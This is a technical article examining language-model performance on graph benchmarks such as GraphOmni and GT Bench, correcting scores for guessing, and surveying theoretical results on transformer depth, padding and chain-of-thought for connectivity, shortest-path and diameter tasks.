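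Path length also affects GraphOmni's shortest-path scores. In one of the random families, the largest graphs average 26 nodes and 179 edges, which is more than half of the 325 possible pairs. If Xu and colleagues picked the two end nodes at random, the shortest path was a single edge more than half the time, so the task was often little more than checking whether an edge exists. Most of the remaining questions would require finding only one shared neighbour, and two nodes in a graph this dense typically have several.

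### Graphs from films and molecules

Xu and colleagues conclude that their results on film-industry networks and molecules, with 20 graphs of each kind per size group, agree with those on synthetic graphs. The broad pattern does hold, but some of the scores for 20–30 nodes changed a great deal:

| Task | o4-mini, synthetic | o4-mini, real | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, synthetic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, real |
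|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 88.6 | 95.8 | 87.9 | 92.1 |
| Diameter | 34.6 | 64.1 | 56.7 | 43.0 |
| BFS order | 32.5 | 44.7 | 26.8 | 41.4 |
| Triangle counting | 17.5 | 65.3 | 15.9 | 34.8 |

Claude led o4-mini by 22 points on diameter questions but trailed it by 21 points when the graphs were real. The ranking therefore depends on the source of the graphs, and Claude's lead is weak evidence of which model is better at finding diameters in general. Both models still scored far higher on shortest-path questions than on diameter questions.

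Triangle scores may also have risen because the right answer for a molecule is usually 0, since rings of three atoms are uncommon in molecules. A model that always answered 0 could score nearly 50% on the combined set. The four small open models that Xu and colleagues tested scored 10% or less on the largest graphs, so they clearly weren't doing this. A model can score lower than it would by always giving the most common answer.

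Xu and colleagues argue that real graphs can make a test too easy, since nearly all of them are connected and contain a cycle. This is convincing for connectivity, where both models scored above 95% at every size, but less convincing for cycle check. If nearly every graph had a cycle, a model that always answered "yes" would score close to 100%, but o4-mini scored 89.7% on the largest graphs and the small models scored between 45% and 59% across the three sizes. Either these models often miss cycles, or the sample contained more graphs without cycles than Xu and colleagues suggest.

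### Scores and formal difficulty

Shortest path, diameter and triangle counting are polynomial-time problems, meaning that the number of steps needed to solve them grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of nodes. For NP-hard problems, which include the yes-or-no problems called NP-complete, the known exact methods can take exponentially many steps. Xu and colleagues didn't find a sharp drop in accuracy from the polynomial-time problems to the NP-hard ones.

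The tests included two NP-hard problems, Hamiltonian circuit and Max-Cut. A Hamiltonian circuit is a route that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. Max-Cut means dividing the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. o4-mini solved 34.7% of the Max-Cut problems on graphs of 21–25 nodes, almost the same as its diameter score on graphs of 20–30 nodes.

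Scores also differ widely within a class. The four closed models in GraphOmni's main table averaged 91.9% on connectivity and 27.2% on BFS order, though both tasks take a single search. The classes describe how work grows in the worst case as graphs become very large, so they don't determine how hard a particular 25-node graph is, how long the answer must be or how easy the answer is to guess.

Guessing can inflate scores on Hamiltonian-circuit questions. Half of Xu and colleagues' graphs had a circuit, and for those the model had to write it out. On the largest graphs, o4-mini scored 55.6% overall but only 18.5% on those with a circuit, so it must have been right on about 93% of those without one. Always answering "no" would have scored 50% without finding any circuits, so the overall score is a poor measure of how often o4-mini found one.

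Models seem to do much better on the same problem in GT Bench, a newer test from a different team. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 24 kinds of graph problem in four text formats. The models averaged 83.4% on deciding whether a dense graph has a Hamiltonian circuit, which is an NP-complete problem, and about 50% on finding shortest-path length in dense graphs, which is a polynomial-time problem.

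However, the Hamiltonian question asks only whether a circuit exists, and nearly every dense random graph has one. With 25 nodes and edge probability 0.5, the expected number of circuits is

(24! / 2) × (1/2)²⁵ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵.

A large average doesn't guarantee that every graph has a circuit, but the usual obstacle, a node with fewer than two edges, has less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of appearing in a graph of this kind. Unless the benchmark deliberately included dense graphs without a circuit, always answering "yes" without looking at the graph would score close to 100%, which is better than 83.4%.

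Other GT Bench scores point the same way:

- An Eulerian circuit uses every edge exactly once and returns to its start. It requires every node to have an even number of edges, which is rare in a random graph. The models averaged 99.6% on whether sparse graphs had one, so "no" was probably almost always right.
- On the length of the shortest cycle in a dense graph, the models averaged about 86%. Nearly all dense graphs contain a triangle, so the answer is nearly always 3. When they had to count the triangles in dense graphs, they averaged about 17%.
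- On the diameter of trees with 29–31 nodes, they averaged about 37%. These trees can have many different diameters, which makes guessing much less useful.

Xu, Wang and colleagues designed the benchmark to test multi-step algorithmic reasoning and also use it to compare text formats. They can still compare formats when the answers are lopsided, but a high average on an NP-complete question is not evidence that the models can solve it.

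### What remains after correction

A simple way to correct for guessing is to ask how much of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score a model covers:

corrected score = 100 × (accuracy − baseline) / (100 − baseline).

A score of 0 means no better than the baseline, and 100 means perfect. The table applies this scale to connectivity and diameter on GraphOmni's graphs of 20–30 nodes. The baseline for connectivity is 66.4%. Diameter has two baselines, the published 3.7% and an estimated 25% from always answering 2.

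| Model | Raw: connectivity / diameter | Corrected connectivity | Corrected diameter (3.7%) | Corrected diameter (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.0 / 56.7 | 91 | 55 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 / 45.6 | 72 | 43 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 / 34.6 | 76 | 32 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 / 18.6 | 24 | 15 | −8 |

With the published baselines, Llama's gap shrinks from 56 points to 9, because always answering "yes" would give it most of its connectivity score. But this comparison is unfair to connectivity, because its baseline is the most common answer, while the diameter baseline is a random number. With the 25% estimate as the diameter baseline, Llama's gap is about 33 points, and its diameter score is below the baseline. For the three stronger models, the gap is roughly 30 to 60 points with either diameter baseline.

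The gap between shortest path and diameter is harder to correct for guessing because shortest path has no credible baseline. Even with the implausible 50% baseline, o4-mini's corrected score would be 77 on shortest path, compared with 32 on diameter using the published baseline. GPT-4o's scores would be 50 and 43, so its gap would nearly disappear. The chance of guessing a correct path is probably much lower than 50%, so the true correction to the shortest-path scores should be smaller.

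On the easy questions, guessing can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 100% for counting nodes in GraphQA, because the graphs have from 5 to 20 nodes. If guessing would get 50% on edge existence, correcting for it lowers the model's score from 87% to 74%, which is still good.

None of these corrections accounts for path length. The shortest path between two random nodes in a dense graph often has only one or two edges, while the diameter is the distance between the two nodes that are farthest apart. Some of the remaining gap may come from comparing short paths with longer ones. Separating the effect of path length from that of question type would require testing models on both the diameter of a graph and the shortest path between its two farthest nodes.

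## What can a transformer compute about a graph without writing out steps?

In a single forward pass, a transformer with one layer can count a graph's nodes or look up an edge. Telling whether a path joins two nodes takes a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. The same depth is enough for shortest paths and the diameter if the network is wider or has blank tokens to work in. These are proofs that suitable weights exist, but training doesn't always find them and sometimes produces a shortcut that fails on unusual graphs.

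### Three classes of task

Sanford and colleagues classified graph tasks by the size of transformer they could prove was enough to solve them. They measure the input by N, which is roughly the number of nodes plus the number of edges (17 for the eight-node example). A transformer's depth is its number of layers, and its width (or embedding dimension) is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Some of the constructions also need padding, which is blank tokens that give the network more positions to compute in.

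| Class | Tasks | Depth | Width | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Node count, edge count, edge existence, node degree | 1 | O(log N) | None |
| Parallelizable | Connectivity, cycle check | O(log N) | O(N^ε) | Polynomial (none for connectivity) |
| Search | Shortest path, diameter | O(log N) | O(N^(1/2+ε)) | None |

O(log N) means at most some constant times log N once N is large, and ε is any positive number, however small. "Polynomial" means at most a fixed power of N. Depth grows slowly under these formulas, since log₂ N is about 10 when N is 1,000 and about 20 when N is a million. Over the same range, √N, roughly the width in the last row, rises from about 32 to 1,000.

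The two harder classes come from research on parallel computing, in which many machines with small memories work at once and exchange messages in rounds. Researchers had shown that a method for any one task in a class can be turned into a method for any other task in that class by adding a fixed number of rounds. Sanford and colleagues proved that the layers of a transformer can simulate these rounds, so they could apply the earlier results to transformers.

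The proofs assume that, between attention steps, the network can compute any function of the numbers at a single position, so the only bottleneck is moving information between positions. A real network can compute less, so the impossibility results still apply to it, but the possibility results may overstate what it can do.

### Looking up an edge and counting

In an attention step, the network calculates three lists of numbers for each position, called a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. It then raises e to the power of each score, scales the results so that they sum to 1, and uses them as weights to average the values. This operation is called an attention head, and a layer can have several.

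To look up an edge this way, Sanford and colleagues give each node a list of sines and cosines, chosen so that a node's list scores a large number s against itself and close to 0 against any other node's list. An edge's list is roughly the sum of the lists for its two ends. The question "Does an edge join C and D?" therefore scores about 2s against the edge C–D, about s against B–D, which shares one end, and about 0 against F–G. Each edge's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, so with s = 20 the weight on C–D is nearly 500 million times the weight on B–D.

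The question token matches itself as well as it matches the token for the edge C–D. The construction gives the question token the value 0 and every other token the value 2. If C–D is in the graph, its token and the question token share the attention weight equally, so the average value is about 1. If the edge is missing, the question token takes nearly all the weight, and the average is close to 0. A width of O(log N) is enough because the number of nearly orthogonal vectors grows exponentially with their dimension.

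Counting also uses an average. To count the nodes, the network attends equally to the question token and all the node tokens, with a value of 1 for the question and 0 for each node. With eight nodes the average is 1/9, so the network inverts it and subtracts 1 to get 8. It counts the edges the same way, and with nine edges the average is 1/10. To find the degree of D, it attends equally to the question token, D's own token and the tokens for the three edges at D. The average is 1/5, and inverting it and subtracting 2 gives 3.

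The averages get closer together as the count grows. Counts of 8 and 9 give averages that differ by about 0.011, but for 40 and 41 the difference is only about 0.0006. Sanford and colleagues assume the network's arithmetic is precise enough to tell these apart. A trained model's arithmetic might not be, which could partly explain why models count edges less accurately than nodes.

The construction also assumes that each edge is a single token, but in ordinary text the two nodes of an edge are separate tokens. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies directed graphs in which each edge is written as a source token followed by a target token. It shows that a single layer can find the node a given node points to only if its capacity (heads × width × bits per number) grows at least in proportion to the number of edges, because the target token contains no record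 of its source.

A second layer solves this problem. The first layer copies each source into the token after it, and the second can then look up the pair. The extra layer matters little for current language models, which have dozens, but edge existence is a one-layer task only if the two ends of each edge have already been combined.

### Why one layer can't find a path

For connectivity, shortest path and cycle check, a single layer needs a width that grows almost in proportion to N. The proof uses a graph made of parallel lanes between a start S and an end T:

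```
     a1 --- m1      b1
    /                 \
S --- a2     m2 --- b2 --- T
    \                 /
     a3 --- m3 --- b3
```

Each lane can have a left-hand link (a–m), a right-hand link (m–b), both, or neither. S and T are connected only if some lane has both, as the third does here. If Alice knows only the left-hand links and Bob knows only the right-hand ones, they must exchange at least r bits in the worst case to find out whether any of the r lanes has both, according to a classic result about communication.

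An attention head must compress all the left-hand links into one weighted average and a total weight before the network combines them with anything on the right. With H heads of width m, these summaries hold about H × m × log N bits in total. Since r can be proportional to N, H × m must be at least proportional to N / log N. Looking up an edge avoids this problem because the question specifies the one entry that matters, whereas here any lane might be the complete one.

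The same graph can be adapted for shortest path and cycle check. Every complete lane has four edges, so Sanford and colleagues add a detour with five. The shortest path from S to T then has length 4 if a lane is complete and 5 if not, so a network that can find this length can also solve connectivity. For cycle check, they instead add an edge between S and T, which closes a cycle exactly when a lane is complete.

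This bound concerns large graphs. A 29-node graph has room for only nine lanes, so the summary needs nine bits, and a layer in a current language model passes on thousands of numbers. This limit therefore doesn't explain why models fail on benchmark graphs of 20 to 30 nodes.

### Doubling the reach

With more layers, a network can find long paths surprisingly quickly. The usual method is path doubling. If it has worked out which nodes lie within k steps of each other, it can find all pairs within 2k steps in one more round, by checking whether they have a midpoint within k steps of both. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, write this as a rule for building a table B:

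B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) is true if, for some node k, B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true.

B₀ contains the edges themselves and also counts each node as reaching itself. After ℓ rounds, the table covers every path of up to 2^ℓ edges. In the eight-node example, it fills up as follows:

| Rounds | Longest path covered | Nodes reached from A | Pairs joined (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | B, C | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | B, C, D | 17 |
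| 2 | 4 | B, C, D, E, F, G | 27 |
| 3 | 8 | B, C, D, E, F, G, H | 28 |

The last pair to join is A and H, which are 5 edges apart. Their midpoint could be E, which is 3 edges from A and 2 from H. Breadth-first search from A needs five levels to reach H, while doubling needs three rounds and handles all the other pairs at the same time. A shortest path in a graph of n nodes has at most n − 1 edges, so log₂ n rounds (rounded up) are always enough, which is ten for a graph of 1,000 nodes.

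Doubling also helps with depth-first search, which follows one branch until it runs out and then backs up to try another. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) edges when it chooses which branch to take. That is 2 edges with three layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten.

### The number of layers and the cost in padding

Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that performs path doubling. Its input consists of one token for each entry in the adjacency matrix, then n³ padding tokens and the two nodes in question. Each padding token represents one combination of a start, a midpoint and an end, and checks whether both halves of that path exist. The next layer combines the results for each pair of nodes, so each round of doubling takes two layers. The network also needs 18 layers outside these rounds, 17 of them at the start, mostly to work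 out which nodes each position represents.

The total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for a graph with n nodes, where the brackets mean rounding up. It follows that d layers are enough to solve connectivity on any graph with up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes. For 32 layers, the depth of the smaller Llama 3.1 model, that gives 64 nodes. The paper's introduction gives 128, which is also correct, because the simpler formula allows for rounding and 128, as a power of two, doesn't need it.

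In practice, padding limits the size of the graph long before the number of layers does. With n³ blank padding tokens for n nodes, 8 nodes need only 512 tokens, but 64 nodes need 262,144 and 128 nodes need about 2.1 million. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the limit for an 80-layer model, 2.1 billion nodes, as practically unbounded, but a graph of that size would need about 10²⁸ padding tokens.

Benchmark prompts don't normally include this kind of padding, so the construction doesn't describe how a language model processes an edge list. It does show that 32 layers can be enough. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 8 points above the "always yes" baseline on GraphOmni's connectivity questions with 20–30 nodes, well below the 64 nodes that the construction is guaranteed to handle.

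### Does padding also solve the search tasks?

Sanford and colleagues showed that a narrow network with logarithmic depth and polynomial padding can solve the parallelizable tasks, but left open whether such a network can also solve search tasks. Later work in effect shows that it can.

One piece of evidence is that the doubling construction also works on directed graphs, whose edges run in only one direction. Deciding whether a directed path leads from one node to another is itself a search task in the hierarchy, and is harder in theory than the undirected version. In another paper, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved the more general result that transformers of logarithmic depth with polynomial padding can solve every problem in the complexity class NL.

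NL contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve by guessing, using memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size. "Is the distance from B to F at most 3?" is one of them, because the machine can guess a path one node at a time and store only the current node and the number of steps taken. "Is the diameter at most 5?" is another, because the machine can do the same for each pair of nodes in turn. A network can find the exact distance or diameter by testing every possible value in parallel, with a separate block of padding for each.

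The two teams use slightly different mathematical models of a transformer. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, attention goes only to the positions with the highest score and splits evenly among ties, while real attention gives every position some weight. This difference probably doesn't matter here because, according to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), what padded transformers can compute changes little with the type of attention or the width, provided each position has enough memory to identify other positions.

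The line between parallelizable and search tasks is less firm than it looks in the table. Sanford and colleagues had no construction for shortest path as small as the one for connectivity, but they did not prove that shortest path needs a larger transformer. With enough padding, logarithmic depth suffices for both.

### Is logarithmic depth necessary?

Path doubling proves that logarithmic depth is enough for connectivity. The argument that a narrow network needs at least that much depth rests on a conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture concerns distinguishing a single ring of n nodes from two separate rings of n/2 nodes each. With n = 8, that means one ring of eight or two rings of four. Both graphs have eight edges, and every node has exactly two neighbours, so a node's immediate surroundings look the same in either graph.

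The conjecture is that machines whose memory grows more slowly than n need at least a constant times log n rounds of messages to tell the two apart. An earlier theorem shows that such machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth. If the conjecture holds, a transformer whose total width across heads is O(N^ε), for some ε below 1, needs depth of at least a constant times log N for every parallelizable task, even with polynomial padding. Researchers use the conjecture widely, but it has not been proved.

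The bound also disappears once the network is wide enough. Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, proved that two layers can tell one ring from two if the width is proportional to n. A ring has only n edges, so the network can gather the whole graph at one position and work out the answer there. A general graph can have around n²/2 edges, too many to gather, but they sketch a proof that a random compression of the graph preserves, with high probability, enough information to decide connectivity. This needs a width only slightly greater than linear.

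This case is more realistic for benchmark graphs. Yehudai and colleagues point out that many common graph datasets average fewer than 40 nodes, and that transformers applied to graphs are often much wider than that. But their two-layer solution also relies on unrestricted computation at a single position. A real network would have to learn to solve the whole problem there, which could be very hard even with all the information in one place.

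### What a small transformer learns from examples

The 60-million-parameter transformers that Sanford and colleagues trained from scratch on the GraphQA tasks had 12 layers and a width of 768. Each learned from either 1,000 or 100,000 examples of its task. The table gives the percentage of right answers on new graphs:

| Task | Class | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | Retrieval | 100.0 | 100.0 |
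| Edge count | Retrieval | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Edge existence | Retrieval | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| Node degree | Retrieval | 31.5 | 91.7 |
| Connectivity | Parallelizable | 92.9 | 98.0 |
| Cycle check | Parallelizable | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| Shortest path | Search | 57.4 | 97.2 |
| Triangle counting | – | 33.4 | 40.5 |

The classes don't predict which tasks were easier to learn. After 1,000 examples, the transformer was much better at shortest path (57.4%) than at node degree (31.5%), although one layer is enough for node degree. A graph neural network, which passes information only along the graph's edges, reached 99.4% on node degree with the same examples. The examples were therefore enough to learn node degree, but the transformer needed many more. On shortest path with 100,000 examples, the transformer outperformed the best graph network, which reached only 72.6%.

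The high scores on connectivity and cycle check are less impressive than they look. One of the graph networks scored 83.8% on connectivity and 83.2% on cycle check whichever training set it used, which suggests that it always gave the most common answer. Cycle check on these graphs also mostly amounts to spotting a triangle. The shortest cycle had more than three edges in only 3.2% of the 1,000 instances that Sanford and colleagues examined.

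The theory is about worst-case graphs, such as two long rings, whereas GraphQA's graphs are so dense that most distances are 1 or 2. A score of 97.2% on shortest path therefore shows that a small transformer can learn to find short distances in small, dense graphs, but it provides little evidence about whether the network learned path doubling.

### Shortcuts and search inside trained networks

Researchers can find out which method a network has learned by testing it on graphs unlike those in its training data or by examining its internal calculations. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) did both in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They trained two-layer transformers to predict whether a path joins each pair of nodes in a random 20-node graph. The networks almost always got every pair right on new random graphs, but almost never did on graphs made of two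 separate ten-node chains or two separate cliques.

The networks were large enough for the chains. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle distances of up to 3^L, because each layer can join three stretches of path, whereas doubling joins two. Two layers can therefore cover 9 edges, the length of a ten-node chain. In practice, trained two-layer and three-layer networks were at least 99% accurate up to these limits, 9 and 27 edges respectively, and unreliable beyond them.

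The problem was in the training data. Ye and colleagues showed that the weights of their simplified network split into two parts. One combines short paths into longer ones, and the other uses only the number of edges at each node. This edge-counting shortcut often works in random graphs, because two nodes with many edges are usually connected. It fails in a pair of cliques, where every node has many edges but no path connects the two cliques.

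When the training data includes many pairs of connected nodes that are farther apart than the network can reach, the network can get those examples right only by using the shortcut, so training strengthens the shortcut. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with distances over 9 and trained the two-layer transformers again, the transformers now generalised to chains and cliques. But one-layer networks trained only on distances up to 2 failed to extend their method to distance 3, which was within their reach.

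These experiments give some support to Wang and colleagues' suspicion that language models rely on how often a node appears in the prompt. The models Wang and colleagues tested also did badly on chains and cliques. But Ye and colleagues gave small networks an adjacency matrix as numbers, so their result shows how such a shortcut can arise without showing that GPT-3 had learned this one.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) reports similar sensitivity to the training data. Its six-layer networks had to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal in a directed graph without cycles. In ordinary random graphs, the goal or a dead end is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on these did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead. Another network, trained on graphs designed to require every search depth equally often, was almost perfect. When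 the training set stopped at 12 steps, however, the network could look 13 or 14 steps ahead but no further.

To identify the method, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights, noted which changes affected the answer, and traced the important ones back through the layers. In most cases they found a form of path doubling, which they call path merging. Each node's position holds a set of nodes reachable from it, and an attention step merges two overlapping sets into a larger one. The sets can double in size at every layer, but the trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. The networks had more layers than they needed, so training did not reward the most efficient merges.

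Training became less reliable as the graphs grew. With eight layers and a width of only 16, almost no training runs succeeded on the largest graphs. Making the networks larger while keeping the graphs at 31 nodes didn't consistently reduce the training needed to solve the task. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, though they allow that much larger models might behave differently. Their networks were tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about large language models.

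Training can also produce a method unlike layer-by-layer search. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer, trained to predict shortest paths, that represents each edge as a list of numbers and uses the distances between these lists to choose its route. The paper contrasts this with an earlier six-layer network, trained on binary trees, that repeated one step of the search in each layer. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether depth helps as much in training as in theory. They used a problem without graphs, in which the network combines a long series of rearrangements of five items. Each doubling of the series' length took about 4.8 more layers, in line with the theory's prediction that the depth needed grows with the logarithm of the length.

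### Where the hierarchy and the scores disagree

Triangle counting is among the hardest graph tasks for language models, but in theory it needs less depth than connectivity. Sanford and colleagues proved that depth O(log log N) is enough to count triangles, with width O(N^ε) and, for some dense graphs, padding. When N is a million, log₂ log₂ N is only about 4.3.

Yehudai and colleagues proved that a wider transformer, with width proportional to n, needs only a fixed number of layers to multiply an adjacency matrix by itself a fixed number of times. In the third power, the diagonal entries count the three-step walks that return to their starting node. Each triangle produces six of these walks, from three starting points and two directions, so the network can count triangles by adding up the diagonal and dividing by 6. In the eight-node example the sum is 6, which gives one triangle. Yet the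 60-million-parameter network's score rose only from 33.4% to 40.5% with a hundred times more training data, so the depth a task needs in theory is a poor guide to how hard exact counting is to learn.

The hierarchy also doesn't explain the gap between shortest path and diameter, because it classes both as search tasks. Sanford and colleagues proved that if a transformer can solve one search task, another transformer can solve any other with a fixed number of extra layers and at most about N³ extra padding tokens. They treat the extra layers as negligible for large graphs.

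Path doubling shows why shortest-path and diameter questions are so close in this setting. Suppose the table stores the shortest distance found so far for each pair instead of "true" or "false". In each round, the network updates a pair's entry by trying every midpoint and keeping the smallest sum of the two halves. After three rounds in the eight-node example, the table contains all 28 distances. The distance between B and F is one entry, 3, and the diameter is the largest entry, 5. Once the network has found a single pair's distance this way, it needs only one more step, taking the maximum, to find the diameter.

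On GraphOmni's graphs of 20–30 nodes, o4-mini scored 54 points higher on shortest path than on diameter. A difference of a few layers can't account for a gap that large, and o4-mini doesn't have to answer in a single pass. When a model works in writing, computing the other 27 distances needed for the diameter takes extra steps that a single pass doesn't require.

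## Why does diameter take so much more work than one shortest path?

One breadth-first search finds a shortest path between two nodes, while the usual method for finding the diameter runs a search from every node. A graph of 27 nodes therefore takes 27 searches instead of one, and a model that reasons in writing has to write the steps one after another. Some graphs allow a shortcut, but no known method avoids most of this work on every graph. The extra steps also give the model more chances to make a mistake, although its accuracy falls much less than a simple calculation predicts.

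### Counting the steps

BFS takes each node from the queue once and reads its list of neighbours. Every edge appears in two of those lists, so a search of a graph with V nodes and E edges reads 2E entries. The total work is O(V + E). Searching from every node multiplies that work by V, which gives O(V(V + E)).

The second graph in this table is about the size of those in GraphOmni's group of 20–30 nodes.

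| | Eight-node example | 27 nodes, 78 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Entries read in one search | 18 | 156 |
| Entries read in a search from every node | 144 | 4,212 |
| Pairs of nodes | 28 | 351 |

A search that stops when it reaches its goal reads even less. In the example, a search from B to F reads 11 of the 18 entries. If the two nodes share an edge, the search reads at most the first node's list.

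The difference grows with the size of the graph. If a graph has twice as many edges as nodes, doubling its size doubles the work of one search and quadruples the work of finding the diameter.

### What written steps make possible

Under standard conjectures, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't decide connectivity in a single pass on graphs of every size. A long enough chain of thought removes this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, a simplified computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, by writing t steps in its chain of thought.

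In this construction, each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To produce the next token, the network needs the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape. The network has no actual tape, so it adds up all the recorded moves to get the position, then finds the latest token that records a write there.

Attention makes this harder because it computes averages instead of sums. Position 3 appears as 3/6 after six steps and as 3/12 after twelve. But the network can also compute 1/6 and 1/12, and the vectors (3/6, 1/6) and (3/12, 1/12) point in the same direction. Scaling both to the same length makes them identical, so an attention head can match them. Merrill and Sabharwal call this a layer-norm hash, after the scaling operation transformers already contain.

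A written graph search needs the same kind of lookup. The model can't erase entries from its queue, so nodes stay in the text after the search has processed them, and the model has to work out which ones it still has to process.

Imitating a Turing machine is a roundabout way to run BFS, because the machine has to move along its tape to reach each entry. Even so, a number of steps proportional to n² is enough for directed connectivity, where n is the input length. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the polynomial-time problems, which include computing the diameter. Very short chains add little, as Merrill and Sabharwal show in their later paper on depth: a transformer with a chain of about log n steps stays within TC⁰, which also contains everything a fixed-depth transformer can compute in one pass.

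*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved a similar result for dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table whose later entries depend on earlier ones. A transformer of constant size can write out the table and the answer if each entry depends on a fixed number of earlier entries and input tokens. It can do this because its effective depth grows with the length of its chain of thought.

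Shortest paths fit this description. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm numbers the nodes and allows paths to pass through node 1, then through nodes 1 and 2, and so on. If D_k(i, j) is the shortest distance from i to j using only the first k nodes as stops, then

D_k(i, j) = min( D_{k−1}(i, j), D_{k−1}(i, k) + D_{k−1}(k, j) ).

Each entry in the table depends on three earlier ones. Feng and colleagues also allow a final step that takes the largest of many entries, which gives the diameter. However, the table has n³ entries beyond its first layer, or 19,683 for 27 nodes, so BFS from every node takes less writing.

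These results are also proofs that suitable weights exist. Feng and colleagues also trained small networks on arithmetic, linear equations and two dynamic-programming tasks. Three-layer networks trained on worked steps were nearly perfect on all four tasks. Networks trained to give only the answer mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers.

### How short can the chain be?

For reachability, which asks whether a directed path leads from one node to another, the chain of thought has to grow with the number of edges. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a graph with V nodes and E edges, the minimum length is proportional to E log V, roughly the number of bits needed to write out the edge list.

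The proof turns a simpler problem, parity, into a graph. Parity asks whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The graph can be drawn as two parallel tracks, with a pair of nodes for each digit. A 0 continues both tracks straight, and a 1 makes them cross. So a path that starts on the upper track ends on the lower one exactly when the number of 1s is odd.

A solver can't ignore any digit in a parity problem, because changing one always changes the answer. Amiri and colleagues study transformers in which each attention head looks at a single position. They show that if the chain is much shorter than the input, one can set some of the digits so that every head attends to them and the output no longer depends on the rest. The parity still depends on the remaining digits, so the transformer must sometimes be wrong.

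Writing out BFS matches this minimum up to a constant factor. Amiri and colleagues also trained small transformers on random directed graphs of 5 to 35 nodes. The transformers were always right with a chain of this length, but without one they beat chance only on very small graphs.

In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) instead make the simplifying assumption that only a fixed amount of information can pass from an earlier part of the text to a later part each time the model writes a token. Reachability then needs a number of tokens at least proportional to E. The two assumptions give different results for parity, which is easy under this one and hard under the other, so their agreement about reachability is some evidence that the minimum isn't an artifact of either simplification.

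Tomlinson and colleagues also gave reachability questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on graphs with up to 101 nodes and at most three times as many edges. With reasoning on, it was nearly always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. With reasoning off and no written steps, its accuracy fell to chance as the graphs grew. Letting it write 50 or 100 words raised accuracy only partway, but 200 words made it nearly perfect at 101 nodes. A graph of that size could have 303 edges, so the model wasn't writing down every one. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns worst-case graphs and leaves the constant open.

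Neither proof covers the diameter. Tomlinson and colleagues leave open whether any problem in the more realistic version of their model needs a chain of thought that grows faster than its input. So no one has ruled out a method that finds the diameter in about as many tokens as reachability takes, though the known methods take far more.

Results about the running time of ordinary programs don't settle this either. As Tomlinson and colleagues explain, one forward pass over n tokens already performs about n² operations. A proof that computing the diameter takes n² operations would therefore not rule out a chain of constant length.

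Much of the extra work comes from having to write the search out in sequence. Each word names one node, so the model has to list the branches one by one. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) examines models that feed a list of numbers back into the network in place of a word. The first of these "continuous thoughts" represents the starting node, and later ones can represent many nodes at once, so a single step can extend every branch of the search.

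A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, can do even better in theory. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that one layer, looped a logarithmic number of times, can use path doubling to answer every reachability question about a graph. But the proof assumes that each position can attend to the whole text, while a position in an ordinary language model can attend only to the text up to that point.

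Training doesn't automatically produce a search that works at any distance. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a looped network trained on paths of up to 5 edges was perfect on paths of up to 8 edges, given enough loops, but its accuracy fell to chance by 10 edges.

### Shortcuts to the diameter

On a tree, which is a connected graph without cycles, two searches are enough to find the diameter. The first starts at any node and finds the node farthest from it. The second starts from that farthest node, and the largest distance it finds is the diameter. A tree of 30 nodes has 29 edges, so this method reads 116 entries, while 30 searches, one from each node, would read 1,740. *Diameter computation on H-minor free graphs and graphs of bounded (distance) VC-dimension* (2019) cites fast exact methods for many other well-structured families of graphs.

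Yet the models tested on GT Bench got most tree diameters wrong, either because they didn't use the two-search method or because they carried it out badly. So having a method that needs little computation doesn't make the question easy for a model.

On a graph with cycles, the same method can give the wrong answer:

```
x           y
|           |
2 --- 1 --- 6
|           |
3 --- 4 --- 5
```

A search from node 1 finds node 4 farthest away, at distance 3. A search from node 4 finds nothing more than 3 edges away, so the method gives a diameter of 3. But x and y are 4 edges apart. (On the graph of nodes A to H, the method happens to give the right answer from every starting node.)

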